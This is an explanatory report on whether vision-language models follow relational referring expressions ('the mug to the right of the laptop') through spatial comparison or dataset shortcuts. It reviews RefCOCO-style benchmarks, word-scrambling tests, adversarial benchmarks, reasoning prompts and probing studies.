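# Direct and relational referring expressions in vision-language models: spatial structure or learned shortcuts

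## What direct and relational referring expressions are

A referring expression is a phrase used to pick out exactly one object, such as "the red mug" or "the mug to the right of the laptop". A household robot or photo editor that takes instructions in ordinary language must work out which object is meant before it can follow them. Developers now mostly build these tools on vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text. Finding the image region that a phrase refers to is called grounding.

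A model can identify "the red mug" by checking each object on its own. To identify "the mug to the right of the laptop", it also has to find the laptop and work out where each mug is relative to it. Researchers disagree about whether current models do this or rely on associations between words, conspicuous objects and familiar scenes.

### The task and its score

Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, set up the task in a form that later work has largely kept. They define a good referring expression as one that lets a listener locate the object. The model receives an image and an expression and returns a bounding box, the upright rectangle that encloses the object. Some versions of the task call for a mask (the object's exact pixels) or a single point instead. The expression must refer to exactly one object. Looser kinds of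 visual grounding, as Sánchez, Mazuecos and colleagues (2022) point out in *What kinds of errors do reference resolution models make*, accept every region that matches a phrase such as "a person".

The score depends on how much the predicted box overlaps the true one. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Mao and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if its IoU exceeded 0.5, and accuracy at IoU 0.5 is the share of predictions that pass. A box of exactly the right size can be shifted sideways by almost a third of its width and still pass, because at one third the boxes share two thirds of a width and cover four thirds, which gives an IoU of exactly 0.5. A box around the wrong object usually fails because it shares no area with the true box. The score doesn't distinguish one wrong object from another. A box on the wrong mug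 and a box on the laptop both count as misses, although the first suggests that the model misjudged the relation and the second that it mixed up which object the phrase was about.

### One-place and two-place descriptions

The distinction between direct and relational expressions is older than computer vision on photographs. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described a program that took typed English and moved toy blocks with a simulated robot arm. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) shows how the program turned "a red cube which supports a pyramid" into five tests. Three check that a first object is a block, is red, and has equal sides. One checks that a second object is a pyramid. The last takes both objects and checks that the first supports the second. The program works down the list, and when a test fails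 it goes back to its last choice and tries another object.

Logicians call a test on one object a one-place predicate and a test on a pair a two-place predicate. The sample conversation with Winograd's program shows why a speaker needs both. When the user told the program to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three of them, it replied that it did not know which one the user meant. When the user asked which cube was sitting on the table, it named the large green one "which supports the red pyramid".

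Many of the programs that came after it, which generated descriptions automatically, used only the one-place kind. Krahmer and van Deemter (2012), in their survey *Computational Generation of Referring Expressions*, note that such programs treated even "wearing a suit" as a single property of the man, without representing the suit. Dale and Haddock (1991), in *Generating Referring Expressions Involving Relations*, extended the method to relations, and one of their examples is relevant to every model discussed below. A room holds two bowls and two tables. One bowl is on the floor, the other is on the first table, and the second table is bare. "The bowl on the table" identifies one bowl, yet neither "the bowl" nor "the table" identifies anything by itself. "Bowl" leaves two candidates. "On" restricts the supporting object to things that have a bowl on them, which leaves the floor and the first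 table. "Table" then rules out the floor, and with it the bowl that stands there. A method that had to identify the table before looking for a bowl on it would fail at the first step, because there are two tables.

In this report, the target is the object to be found, and the landmark is a second object that the speaker uses to describe the target's position or other relation to it. A distractor is another object of the target's category in the same image. A direct expression identifies the target by its own category and features, while a relational expression identifies it only through its relation to a landmark. Sánchez and colleagues make the same distinction for photographs, calling the two types intrinsic and relational.

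Some phrases don't fit clearly into either category. "The giraffe on the left" mentions no landmark, but being on the left is not a feature of the giraffe either. Krahmer and van Deemter observe that if five people join the right side of a picture, everyone who was already there is now on the left. Sánchez and colleagues put phrases with position words in a separate category, "spatial", which overlaps with the relational one. Other phrases mention an unnecessary landmark. "The red mug beside the laptop" is relational in its wording, but if the picture contains only one red mug, a listener can ignore the laptop and still find the mug.

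People often produce such surplus relations. In *The Use of Spatial Relations in Referring Expression Generation*, Viethen and Dale (2008) showed 63 people simple scenes of three objects, cubes and spheres, and had them describe the one under an arrow. Type, size and colour were always enough to identify it, but 231 of the 630 descriptions (36.6 percent) included a spatial relation. Of the participants, 23 never used a relation and 11 used one every time.

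*From Speech-to-Spatial* (Kim, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent count from remote assistance, where one person tells another over a shared view what to select. The researchers studied this to design an augmented-reality system that marks the object a speaker means. Eight instructors each guided a ninth participant to icons on a computer desktop. Of the phrases the researchers noted, 57.6 percent were direct ("the red file"), 31.2 percent were relational ("the one to the left of the yellow file"), and 11.2 percent referred back to something the pair had handled earlier. In this study, instructors used relations when features didn't distinguish the target, for example among folders of similar colour. The percentages are rough because the study was small, with 187 observation notes, and counted repeat attempts after a failed instruction. But around a third of the expressions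 were relational in both this study and the older experiment, so a useful system needs to interpret them correctly.

### The RefCOCO datasets

Most of what researchers know about grounding in photographs comes from three collections of referring expressions, which Yu, Poirson and colleagues (2016) describe and compare in *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions*. All three use images from Microsoft COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with outlines around objects of 80 common categories. The expressions in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ come from a two-player game. The first player saw an image with one object outlined and wrote a phrase for it. The second saw the image and the phrase and clicked on an object. If the click was right, both players scored and swapped roles. Mao and colleagues built RefCOCOg by paying online workers to write descriptions at their own pace and having other workers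 check them by clicking.

| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | two-player game | same game, location words banned | written descriptions, checked by a second worker |
| Expressions | 142,209 | 141,564 | 104,560 |
| Average length in words | 3.61 | 3.53 | 8.43 |
| Phrase for the same giraffe | "giraffe on left" | "giraffe with lowered head" | "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" |

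Players under time pressure wrote only as much as they needed to, while the workers for RefCOCOg often wrote whole sentences. Yu and colleagues banned location words in RefCOCO+ because they wanted players to describe only how an object looks, for example by mentioning a man's spotted yellow shirt and not his place in a row of people. *Visual Position Prompt for MLLM based Visual Grounding* (2025) describes the ban as covering absolute location expressions such as "right" and "top".

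So none of the three datasets is a clean test of relational expressions. RefCOCO+ was designed to favour direct ones. RefCOCO often uses "left" and "right", but in a phrase like "giraffe on left" the word is relative to the frame of the picture or to the other giraffes, so a model needs no landmark to follow it. RefCOCOg comes closest, with descriptions such as a backpack sitting on top of a blue suitcase. But its long phrases often include many details, and the colour of the backpack may be enough to identify it without the suitcase. Mao and colleagues showed that relations can decide the answer. Their model selected the horse for "a dark horse carrying a woman" and the woman for "a woman on the dark horse", which a method that only averaged the word meanings would most likely get wrong. The next section examines how many RefCOCOg expressions depend on word order in this way.

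### Scoring pairs of objects

Early grounding models treated the task as a ranking problem. A separate program proposed candidate boxes, the model scored each one against the expression, and the highest score won. That suits direct expressions. For relational ones, Hu, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Relationships in Referential Expressions with Compositional Modular Networks*, proposed scoring boxes two at a time. Their model first splits the expression into three parts by learning how much weight to give each word in each part, so that "the red apple on top of the bookshelf" yields a target description, a relation and a landmark description. For every pair of boxes it then adds up three scores:

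pair score (A, B) = how well A fits the target description + how well B fits the landmark description + how well A and B fit the relation

The model gives each box A its best score with any partner B, then returns the box with the highest score. This deals with the problem of the two bowls and two tables, because the model doesn't have to choose a landmark before considering targets. The relation score uses only geometry, namely the two boxes' corner coordinates and areas relative to the image. Adding visual features of the boxes did not noticeably improve accuracy. Training required only the correct target box for each phrase, and the model learned to choose suitable landmarks without labels for them.

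Hu and colleagues compared this model with a version that scored single boxes and left out the relation. They tested both on artificial images of coloured shapes, using phrases such as "the green square right of a red circle", and several shapes in each image fitted the target description. The single-box version reached 46.27 percent accuracy and the pair-scoring model 99.99 percent. The gap was much smaller on RefCOCOg, where both versions chose among the annotated objects in each photograph and reached 66.5 and 69.3 percent.

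On RefCOCOg, a model that cannot compare two objects came within three points of one that can. One explanation is that most RefCOCOg expressions do not require the relation, so ignoring it lowers a model's score only slightly. Another is that pair scoring helped less where it was needed, because box corners capture "right of" well but give little information about holding or riding, and because photographs are harder. Both are probably true to some degree. Either way, a good RefCOCOg score is weak evidence that a model uses relations.

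### How current models produce boxes

Current vision-language models contain no explicit pair scores. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector called a visual token (Vo 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). A language model processes the visual tokens together with the words of the request and generates its reply, including the box, token by token. In *GroundingPI* (2026) and *GroundAnything* (2026), the vocabulary includes one token for each whole number from 0 to 999, and a box consists of four of these tokens, for its left, top, right and bottom edges. Software then converts the numbers to pixels by dividing by 999 and multiplying by the width or height of the image. *GAVEL* (2026) also generates coordinates as words, without a separate component for predicting boxes. *CoME-VL* (2026) expresses the probability of a box as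 a product of the probabilities of its coordinates, each of which depends on the image, the request and the coordinates already generated.

*GroundAnything* puts both direct and relational expressions after the words "Locate the target referred to by the following description", a format that does not require the model to find the landmark. When objects stand side by side, a model that writes coordinates in order has nearly settled on an object once it has written the left edge, so any comparison between target and landmark has to happen inside the network before that first number appears. Training does not supervise the comparison either. In *Hi-Token*, for example, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reward their model for box overlap and coordinate accuracy, and a correct box earns the same reward however the model arrived at it.

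### Spatial structure or shortcut

Two competing hypotheses could explain what happens inside the model. The first is that the model uses spatial structure, meaning that it represents where the objects are and compares those positions as the phrase requires. Later sections call these representations location codes, which are components of the model's internal vectors that carry an object's position whatever the object is. If so, the model's answer should change when someone moves the landmark or replaces "right" with "left", and it should stay correct when the objects are in an unusual arrangement.

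The second hypothesis is that the model relies on shortcuts, rules that give the right answer on the test without using the relation stated in the expression. For example, it might match "mug" to the most conspicuous mug, or choose the spot where mugs usually stand in photographs of desks. If so, its answer should stay the same when the landmark moves, and often when the relation is removed from the phrase. Its wrong answers should tend to be ones that would be right in a typical scene. Distractors should greatly reduce its accuracy, especially hard distractors, which fit part of the expression as well as the target does.

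Both hypotheses are compatible with high accuracy on ordinary photographs and lower accuracy on relational expressions. Sánchez and colleagues tested a standard model of the time, which predicted box coordinates directly, on the test set of ReferItGame, the first large collection of phrases from the two-player game. The model found the target for 81.81 percent of intrinsic expressions and 44.59 percent of relational ones. Shortcuts would produce such a gap, but a model that compared positions imperfectly could produce the same numbers, because the relational phrases were also much longer, averaging 6.7 words against 1.5, and described different objects.

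Two pictures that differ only in the landmark's position are much more informative. Suppose three identical mugs stand in a row at horizontal positions 200, 500 and 800 in an image 1,000 units wide, and the phrase is "the first mug to the right of the laptop". When the laptop, which is the landmark, is at 350, the answer is the mug at 500. If only the laptop moves, to 650, the answer becomes the mug at 800.

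| Rule | Laptop at 350 | Laptop at 650 | Expected accuracy | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mug to the right of the laptop | 500 | 800 | 100% | always |
| Rightmost mug in the picture | 800 | 800 | 50% | never |
| Mug nearest to the laptop | 200 or 500 | 500 or 800 | 50% | one time in four |

Choosing the rightmost mug is a natural shortcut for a model that has learned from phrases like "giraffe on left", where the direction word refers to the picture as a whole. The shortcut is right in one picture of each pair, which is better than guessing among three mugs. But its paired consistency, the share of pairs in which a model gets both pictures right, is zero. The same is true of any rule that ignores the laptop, because it picks the same mug in both pictures while the correct mug changes.

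The nearest-mug rule uses the laptop but not the direction. In each picture two mugs are exactly 150 units from the laptop, one on either side, so the rule has to choose between them at random. If the choices are independent, it picks the correct mug in both pictures a quarter of the time, so a tester should compare a model's paired consistency with 25%, not zero. A model that always broke ties towards the right would pass this pair without using the phrase. Changing "right" to "left" exposes the shortcut, because the correct answers become the mugs at 200 and 500, while the model still chooses those at 500 and 800 and gets both pictures wrong.

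## The view that models match words and familiar objects

Moving the landmark in a photograph, as in the example of the laptop and the three mugs, is hard, but changing the words is easy. The researchers who first suspected shortcuts therefore kept the photographs unchanged and scrambled, trimmed or deleted the expressions. They reasoned that if accuracy barely fell, the model could not have depended much on what they had removed.

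On this view, a model can do well on the RefCOCO datasets if it recognises which category of object the phrase is about and has some sense of which object in that category a person is likely to have described.

### Scrambling and trimming the phrase

Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018), in *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, tested two models, the pair-scoring model of Hu and colleagues and CNN+LSTM-MIL, both designed to score each candidate object together with a possible landmark. They trained both from scratch on altered RefCOCOg expressions and tested them on expressions altered in the same way. The models chose among the annotated boxes in each photograph, and the score is the share of items in which the top choice was the target.

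| Input | Pair-scoring model | CNN+LSTM-MIL |
|---|---|---|
| Full expression | 70.5% | 68.4% |
| Words in random order | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| Nouns and adjectives only | 68.7% | 64.4% |
| Nouns only | 64.2% | 59.7% |
| Adjectives only | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| No expression | 41.1% | not tested |

Without verbs and prepositions, a phrase no longer describes how its objects relate, yet the pair-scoring model lost only 1.8 points. That fits the small gain Hu and colleagues got on RefCOCOg by adding the relation. Some spatial information probably remained, because "left" and "right" are often adjectives or nouns.

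In the bottom row, a model that never saw the expression picked the target 41.1 percent of the time, twice as often as random choice (20.4 percent). With two guesses it reached 73.1 percent, more than the full model achieved with one. Cirik and colleagues trace this to Mao and colleagues' selection of objects for RefCOCOg, which included an object only if the picture held two to four of its type. A picture with three suitcases, one backpack and one bench therefore yields expressions only about suitcases. A model can learn this pattern from the pictures alone. Of the 90 object categories in the images, 43 are the target less than 1 percent of the times they appear.

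Cirik and colleagues then built a deliberately simple system of two small networks. One uses only the image to discard unlikely objects, and the other uses the expression only to predict the target's category. The target was among the system's top two choices in 84.2 percent of items and its top three in 95.3 percent, compared with 92.6 and 97.9 percent for the full pair-scoring model.

These figures are less damaging than they look, because when every picture contains two to four objects of the target's type, any system that can identify the category will usually have the target among its first two or three guesses. With a single guess, the crude system scored 48.8 percent, about what choosing at random between two objects of the right type would give, while the full model scored 70.5 percent. Speakers use attributes and relations to distinguish the target from other objects of its type.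 So category matching explains how a model narrows the choice to a few candidates, and something in the rest of the phrase accounts for the other 21.7 points. The trimming test suggests that this was mostly nouns and adjectives.

Retraining also limits the conclusion. A model trained only on shuffled phrases learns to make the most of them, so its score of 67.5 percent measures how much of the task a model can do without word order. The table doesn't show whether a model with ordinary training ignores word order.

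### Swapping the target and the landmark

Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, tested whether people need word order to identify the object. They shuffled the words of every expression in the RefCOCOg test set and asked five online workers per item to pick the object from a set of boxes. In 83.7 percent of items, at least three of the five chose correctly. People can understand a shuffled version of "the short blue bike on the right" because all the words describe one bike, but shuffling "the blue bike behind the red car" makes it unclear which object is in front, which is red, and whether the speaker meant the bike or the car.

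Akula and colleagues used the result to split the test set. Ref-Easy contains the 8,034 expressions that people understood with the words shuffled, and Ref-Hard contains the remaining 1,568. But a model might still do well on Ref-Hard by choosing objects that are often targets in training, so they built a third set, Ref-Adv. For each Ref-Hard expression, they asked workers to write a new one for the objects that people had most often confused with the target, keeping most of the original content words. "The blue bike behind the red car" became "the red car behind the blue bike", and "a chair with a purse hanging from it" became "the purse which is hanging from a chair". The researchers kept a rewrite only if at least two of three other workers could find its target, which left 3,704 expressions.

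The four models tested had all trained on the full RefCOCOg training set. They include GroundNet, which uses a separate program to parse the phrase's grammar, and MattNet, which extends pair scoring with more flexible modules. They also include ViLBERT, a transformer pretrained on a large collection of images and text, which has no built-in component for relations.

| | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv (2020) |
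|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 67.1% | 54.5% | 42.9% |
| Pair-scoring model | 69.6% | 68.6% | 49.5% |
| MattNet | 81.0% | 65.9% | 54.6% |
| ViLBERT | 85.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| People (100 items per set) | 98% | 95% | 96% |

People found all three sets about equally easy. Every model scored 15 to 26 points lower on the rewritten expressions than on the easy ones. Akula and colleagues concluded that the models were using reasoning shortcuts learned in training instead of the structure of the sentence.

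The table also allows a test of the strongest version of that claim, which is that models treat each phrase as an unordered set of words. Such a model would choose the same object for "the blue bike behind the red car" and "the red car behind the blue bike", so it could be right on at most one of them, and its scores on Ref-Hard and Ref-Adv could add up to only about 100 percent. (The limit is approximate because the workers changed some words and wrote more than two rewrites per item on average.) GroundNet's scores add up to 97, so it may well have ignored word order. The pair-scoring model reaches 118, MattNet 121 and ViLBERT 143. By 2020, the best model was getting both phrases right in many swapped pairs, which it could not have done if it ignored word order.

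Akula and colleagues narrowed the gap a little more by training ViLBERT on referring expressions and, at the same time, on questions about relations between objects, such as whether a boy in a red hat is standing next to a yellow bus. The model reached 73.8 percent on Ref-Hard and 73.9 percent on Ref-Adv, while its score on Ref-Easy hardly changed, at 86.2 percent.

Many of the rewrites turn the landmark into the target, as with the chair and the purse. To get them right, a model has to work out which noun names the target, but it may not need to judge positions, since the image may contain only one purse. Ref-Adv therefore measures sensitivity to sentence structure more than it measures spatial comparison.

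### Nouns that draw the model to the wrong object

In *Investigating Compositional Challenges in Vision-Language Models for Visual Grounding* (CVPR 2024), Zeng, Huang and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained on captions. One was OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs to judge how well a text fits an image. For the phrase "pot behind dog", a heat map of the regions that contributed most to CLIP's judgement highlighted the dog.

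The researchers built pairs of phrases for two objects in the same picture and counted a pair as correct only if the model favoured the right object for both phrases. Random guessing would get 25 percent of pairs right. CLIP scored 42.8 percent when the phrases differed in an attribute, such as "brown dog" and "black dog". It scored 9.2 percent when they differed only in the relation, and 11.2 percent when the subject and object nouns were swapped. The last two scores are so far below chance that they mean CLIP usually favoured the same object for both phrases, which random guessing would do half the time.

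Supervised training with boxes did not remove the problem. The best version of Grounding DINO, a detector that learns from labelled boxes and takes text as input, scored 47.0, 13.8 and 25.7 percent on the three kinds of pair. The relation scores come from only 370 pairs, compared with 6,632 for attributes, because the researchers rarely found two similar objects that a relation alone would tell apart.

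Zeng and colleagues blame the way such models learn. CLIP is trained to match a caption to its own image among many others. Few of the competing captions contain the same words in a different arrangement, so a model can succeed by checking whether the named things are present. The heat maps are indirect evidence about current systems, which generate a box in reply to an instruction, but irrelevant nouns still mislead some of these systems. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) reports a test that added context around an instruction without changing its target. Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, fell from 90.7 to 81.7 percent on a score that penalises both missed and surplus objects. Their own system, which uses a language model to guide a separate grounding component, scored 86.1 percent with and without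 the added text. It avoided the weakness but was less accurate than Qwen3.5-9B on plain instructions.

### Similar objects in the same picture

By the mid-2020s, large vision-language models were scoring around 90 percent on the RefCOCO datasets. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores overstate what the models can do. RefCOCO expressions are short, and many pictures contain only one distractor. Long expressions can be even easier, because each extra detail gives the model another way to find the target, and it needs only one. The paper's benchmark has the same name as the set by Akula and colleagues but uses new images and expressions.

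The researchers started from photographs in COCO and OpenImages that contained at least three objects of the same category. They gave GPT-4o each photograph with the candidates numbered, and it picked the two most similar. It then listed features that separated this pair from the other candidates and features that separated the two from each other. It combined one feature of each kind into an expression, sometimes by negating a feature of the other object in the pair. In a scene of several dogs, the result might be "the brown dog that is not lying down", with another brown dog lying down as the hard distractor. When the researchers had asked GPT-4o for a complete expression in a single step, it had used too many details.

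Three annotators then checked every expression, and the researchers kept it only if all three judged it correct and unambiguous and agreed that the picture contained a hard distractor. Only 18.7 percent of the machine-written expressions passed. The benchmark has 5,000 targets, most with machine-written expressions and the rest with expressions written by people. The expressions average 11.5 words.

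Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored 92.7 percent on RefCOCO and 58.3 percent on the 2026 Ref-Adv dataset. InternVL-3-14B, a smaller open model, scored 92.0 and 52.3 percent. Dong and colleagues report that models often chose the hard distractor. How closely the distractors fit the phrase is a more likely explanation for the drop than their number, which averages almost the same in both datasets (3.99 in RefCOCO and 4.01 in Ref-Adv).

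A model that used only the feature separating the similar pair from everything else, and then guessed between the two, would be right half the time. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58.3 percent, not far above that. Some of its errors must have had other causes, such as a badly drawn box, so it probably did use the second feature on a fair number of items. Still, this result is the best single piece of evidence that high scores on the older datasets come from easy choices.

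Dong and colleagues also ran three tests on the expressions, this time without retraining the models. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B were:

| Expression | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Replaced by "the one" | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.3% | 21.4% |
| Words in random order | 82.8% | 78.2% | 75.3% | 41.5% |
| One descriptor deleted | 88.0% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 51.9% |

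When the prompt was only "the one", which identifies nothing, the model still found the target in 35.1 percent of RefCOCO pictures. It scored 92.7 percent with the full phrase, so most of its accuracy comes from the phrase. On RefCOCOg, it scored 38.3 percent with "the one", even though it had to draw the box itself. That is close to the 41.1 percent that Cirik and colleagues measured for a model that had trained without expressions and chose among ready-made boxes. People evidently described predictable objects when they made these datasets, and models may have learned the pattern from training data drawn from the same source. On Ref-Adv the score is 21.4 percent, so guessing what people tend to describe works much less well there.

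Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 9.9 points on RefCOCO (11 percent of its original score) and 16.8 points on Ref-Adv (29 percent) when the words in each expression were shuffled. The losses on RefCOCOg were closer to those on Ref-Adv. Qwen2.5-VL-72B lost 14.6 points on RefCOCOg, and InternVL-3-14B lost 13.6 points on RefCOCOg and 13.7 on Ref-Adv.

These losses count against the claim that current models ignore word order. The 2018 pair-scoring model lost 3 points on shuffled RefCOCOg, but it had been trained on shuffled phrases. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had not, and it lost almost five times as much. Weighting the results of Akula and colleagues by set size gives people a score of about 97 percent on the original RefCOCOg expressions and 83.7 percent on shuffled ones, a loss of about 14 points, which is nearly the same as Qwen's. The comparison is loose, because the people chose from ready-made boxes and voted,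 and because shuffled text is unfamiliar input that could confuse a model for reasons unrelated to meaning. But a model that matched isolated words would have lost far less.

In one test, another language model listed the descriptors in each expression, removed one at random and rewrote the sentence. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score then fell by 4.7 points on RefCOCO and 6.4 on Ref-Adv. Dong and colleagues conclude that Ref-Adv, their benchmark, has far fewer shortcuts, but the two drops differ by only 1.7 points (2.2 for InternVL-3-14B), which is weak support. If each expression contained only the descriptors it needed, removing one should often leave two objects that fit equally well.

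The loss may be small for three reasons. The instructions to GPT-4o allowed phrases that state the same contrast twice, such as "the one sitting rather than standing", and deleting half of such a phrase removes no information. The feature that separates the similar pair from the other candidates is also unnecessary when none of the others shares the remaining feature. Finally, a model that narrows the choice to two objects and guesses between them will still score about 50 percent, so a model that starts at 58.3 percent can't drop much. This last reason makes the test a poor measure of how much of the expression a model uses.

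### Right target, wrong landmark

A model that follows a relational expression should be able to locate the landmark as well as the target. *ReferFlow* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by breaking complex queries into ordered steps and asking the model for bounding boxes at each step. A step counts as correct only if the model finds every object the step refers to and no others. In one type of sequence, called Shift, each new target is identified by its relation, such as position or ownership, to something the model has already had to find.

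On these sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol, a proprietary OpenAI model, found the final target 37.8 percent of the time but got every step right only 24.0 percent of the time, so more than a third of its correct final answers followed an earlier error. For Qwen3.8-27B the figures were 38.1 and 18.4 percent, so about half of its correct final answers followed an earlier error.

If a model gets the box for the laptop wrong but the box for the mug beside it right, it probably found the mug without relying on the laptop, as the shortcut view predicts. However, the scoring also marks a step wrong when the laptop box is slightly too loose or when one object in a group of four is missing. In those cases, the model may still have located the landmark well enough.

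Expressions that fit nothing in the picture also test this view. If the phrase is "the mug to the right of the laptop" and there is no mug on that side, a model should answer that no such object exists, but one that matches words to objects will return some other mug. All the Qwen3-VL models from 2 to 32 billion parameters scored zero on such items in the benchmark *GroundingME* (2026).

A score of exactly zero for every size looks more like a tendency to always produce a box than a failure to read the phrase, since grounding training usually supplies a box for every expression. *RefBench-PRO* (2025) hints that this tendency matters. InternVL3-8B scored 21.3 percent on rejection items posed as a grounding task and 46.8 percent on the same items posed as classification. So at least some of the time, the model could detect the mismatch but produced a box anyway.

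### Reasoning in text before answering

Models that write out their reasoning before answering do better on the 2026 Ref-Adv. Dong and colleagues report results for several versions of Qwen3-VL on Ref-Adv-s, a public subset of 1,142 items. The "instruct" version normally answers at once but can be prompted to reason first. The "thinking" version was trained further to reason at length.

| Qwen3-VL model | Instruct, immediate answer | Instruct, prompted to think first | Thinking version |
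|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 23.5% | 25.2% | 44.4% |
| 8B | 47.2% | 52.3% | 59.5% |
| 32B | 53.4% | 59.0% | 65.6% |
| 235B | 57.3% | 59.3% | 67.1% |

The prompt alone doesn't help reliably. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B from 54.1 to 58.3 percent on the full benchmark but lowered it from 54.0 to 52.4 percent on the public subset. Longer reasoning also helps little when a phrase is simple. Dong and colleagues note that it can reduce accuracy on the RefCOCO datasets, and Gao and colleagues found something similar when they trained their own model, also called ReferFlow. Forcing the model to locate intermediate objects before the target lowered its score on RefCOCOg from 91.1 to 88.7 percent but raised it on GroundingME from 35.2 to 37.9 percent. Letting the model decide when to take intermediate steps gave the best result on both.

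Qwen3-VL-32B rises from 53.4 to 59.0 percent when prompted to think first. The weights and the picture stay the same, so the information for the extra correct answers must already have been available to the model, which did not use all of it when answering immediately. This fits a moderate version of the shortcut view, in which models answer from the category and the most obvious feature when they can and compare candidates only when something makes them do so, but it doesn't fit the strong version, in which they have no other method.

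It is less clear how far this applies to relations. *RefBench-PRO* scores relational items separately and compares three models with and without thinking. Thinking improved all three models' scores on these items, but by widely varying amounts. Qwen3-VL-8B gained only 1.5 points, from 68.9 to 70.4 percent, although it gained 12 points on the public subset of Ref-Adv. Ovis2.5-9B gained 3.6 points and GLM-4.1V-9B gained 10.9, though the GLM comparison was between a base model and a version with different training. All three gained less on items that required common sense (1.0, 0.7 and 7.5 points, respectively).

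The best published Ref-Adv scores for single models have levelled off a little under 70 percent. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, list 68.0 percent for Qwen3.5-397B, the best single model in their comparison on the public subset. Combining the boxes of three smaller models from different developers scored 69.8 percent, and simply averaging the boxes scored 70.2. Gao and colleagues reached 67.7 percent with ReferFlow, a 2-billion-parameter model, after starting from a model that scored 42.5. Two levels of human expert scored 90.3 and 80.6 percent on a random subset, according to the *Ref-Adv* project page (2026). Neither Sato and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues report Ref-Adv scores for the strongest proprietary models of late 2026, so the current best score may be higher.

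ReferFlow gained 25 points at the same model size, which suggests that much of the original deficit came from training. The older datasets also seem to have been poor at exposing that deficit. Gao and colleagues found that Youtu-VL, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored higher than Qwen3.5-27B on RefCOCOg (92.6 to 90.6 percent) but lower on Ref-Adv (48.5 to 66.7 percent).

Sato and colleagues also provide some evidence about whether the remaining errors are systematic. If a model relies on a shortcut, it should repeat the same wrong answer, whereas if it is unsure, its answers should vary. The researchers sampled eight answers per item from Qwen3.5-27B, and their breakdown implies that about a third of its errors were on items where at least seven of the eight answers agreed. Models from different developers also tended to fail on the same items, with a correlation of 0.47 between their errors,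 compared with 0.63 for models from the same family. Shared shortcuts would produce this overlap, but so would items that are hard to see.

### Reading a low score on the 2026 Ref-Adv

The 2026 Ref-Adv supports the claim that models choose the wrong one of two similar objects, which is a broader failing than ignoring landmarks. The benchmark was not designed to isolate spatial relations. GPT-4o could separate two similar objects by colour, posture, clothing, position or any other difference, and Dong and colleagues do not report separate results for expressions that depend on a relation. A model that judged every position correctly but confused "sitting" with "crouching" would do badly on it.

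Negation does not seem to explain why the items are hard, although 21 percent of the expressions contain one, compared with about 1 percent in RefCOCO. In the public subset, where 40 percent of expressions are negated, Sato and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B did better on negated expressions (57.5 percent) than on the others (48.7 percent), averaged over three thresholds for the overlap between boxes.

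Target size may be a factor. The smallest targets are 30 pixels across in Ref-Adv and 105 in RefCOCO, measured by the square root of their area. A small error in the edges of a tiny box can push it below the required overlap even when the model has picked the right object.

Some of the difficulty lies in seeing the objects clearly once the model has found them. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) describes tests in which models reported attributes of a target in pictures with many similar objects. When the researchers drew a box around the target instead of describing it, every model's accuracy rose, by between 6.0 and 25.5 points. This suggests that understanding the description was an obstacle. But even with the box, no model got above about 65 percent, so many errors had another cause.

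A more basic objection to all the tests on RefCOCO, from Cirik and colleagues onwards, is that a model may have other methods even if a shortcut is enough to pass. Finding out whether it does requires testing it on items where the shortcut fails, as in the 2020 Ref-Adv, or examining its internal representations.

*From What to Which* (2026) used a probe, a small network trained to read information from a model's internal vectors, to locate the image region that a phrase refers to. It tested several models without changing their weights. The probe located the region more accurately from the full expression than from the noun alone, which could not happen if the models registered only the object's category. Nouns and spatial modifiers carried the strongest signal, followed by attributes. Words for relations and actions carried a weaker but still consistent signal.

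The weak result for relational words fits the shortcut view, but it is hard to interpret. Even function words such as "the" and "of" carried some information about the target, so the models evidently spread information about an object across the whole phrase. A relation could therefore affect the vector for "mug" but have little effect on the vector for "right".

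## The view that models work from object positions

Changing the words of an expression shows how much a model depends on them, but little about how it finds the object. Researchers who think models represent object positions have therefore examined and altered the models' internal vectors. The two fullest accounts both report finding location codes and changing models' answers by altering those codes, but they disagree about where the codes are. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, find them on the words that name the objects. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, find them mainly on the visual tokens, including those for empty background.

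### Probing, patching and steering

Each layer of a vision-language model updates the vector of every token. The model predicts its next word from the vector of the last token in the prompt, so any information from the picture that affects the answer must pass from the visual tokens to that last token. Researchers use three methods to trace this information.

One method is the probe, which *From What to Which* also used. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply the vector by a table of learned weights, add constants and pick the category with the highest score. If a probe trained on some pictures also works on new ones, the vectors contain the property in a simple form. But the model may not use it; for example, its vectors could encode a mug's position while it still chooses its answer from the word "mug".

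Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in some of its internal vectors. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a photograph and its mirror image with the same question, then copies some vectors at one layer from the second run into the first and lets the remaining layers finish. If the answer changes to that of the second run, the copied vectors carried information that the model uses. Studies usually keep only pairs in which the model answers both inputs correctly, so the results mostly describe how models reach correct answers.

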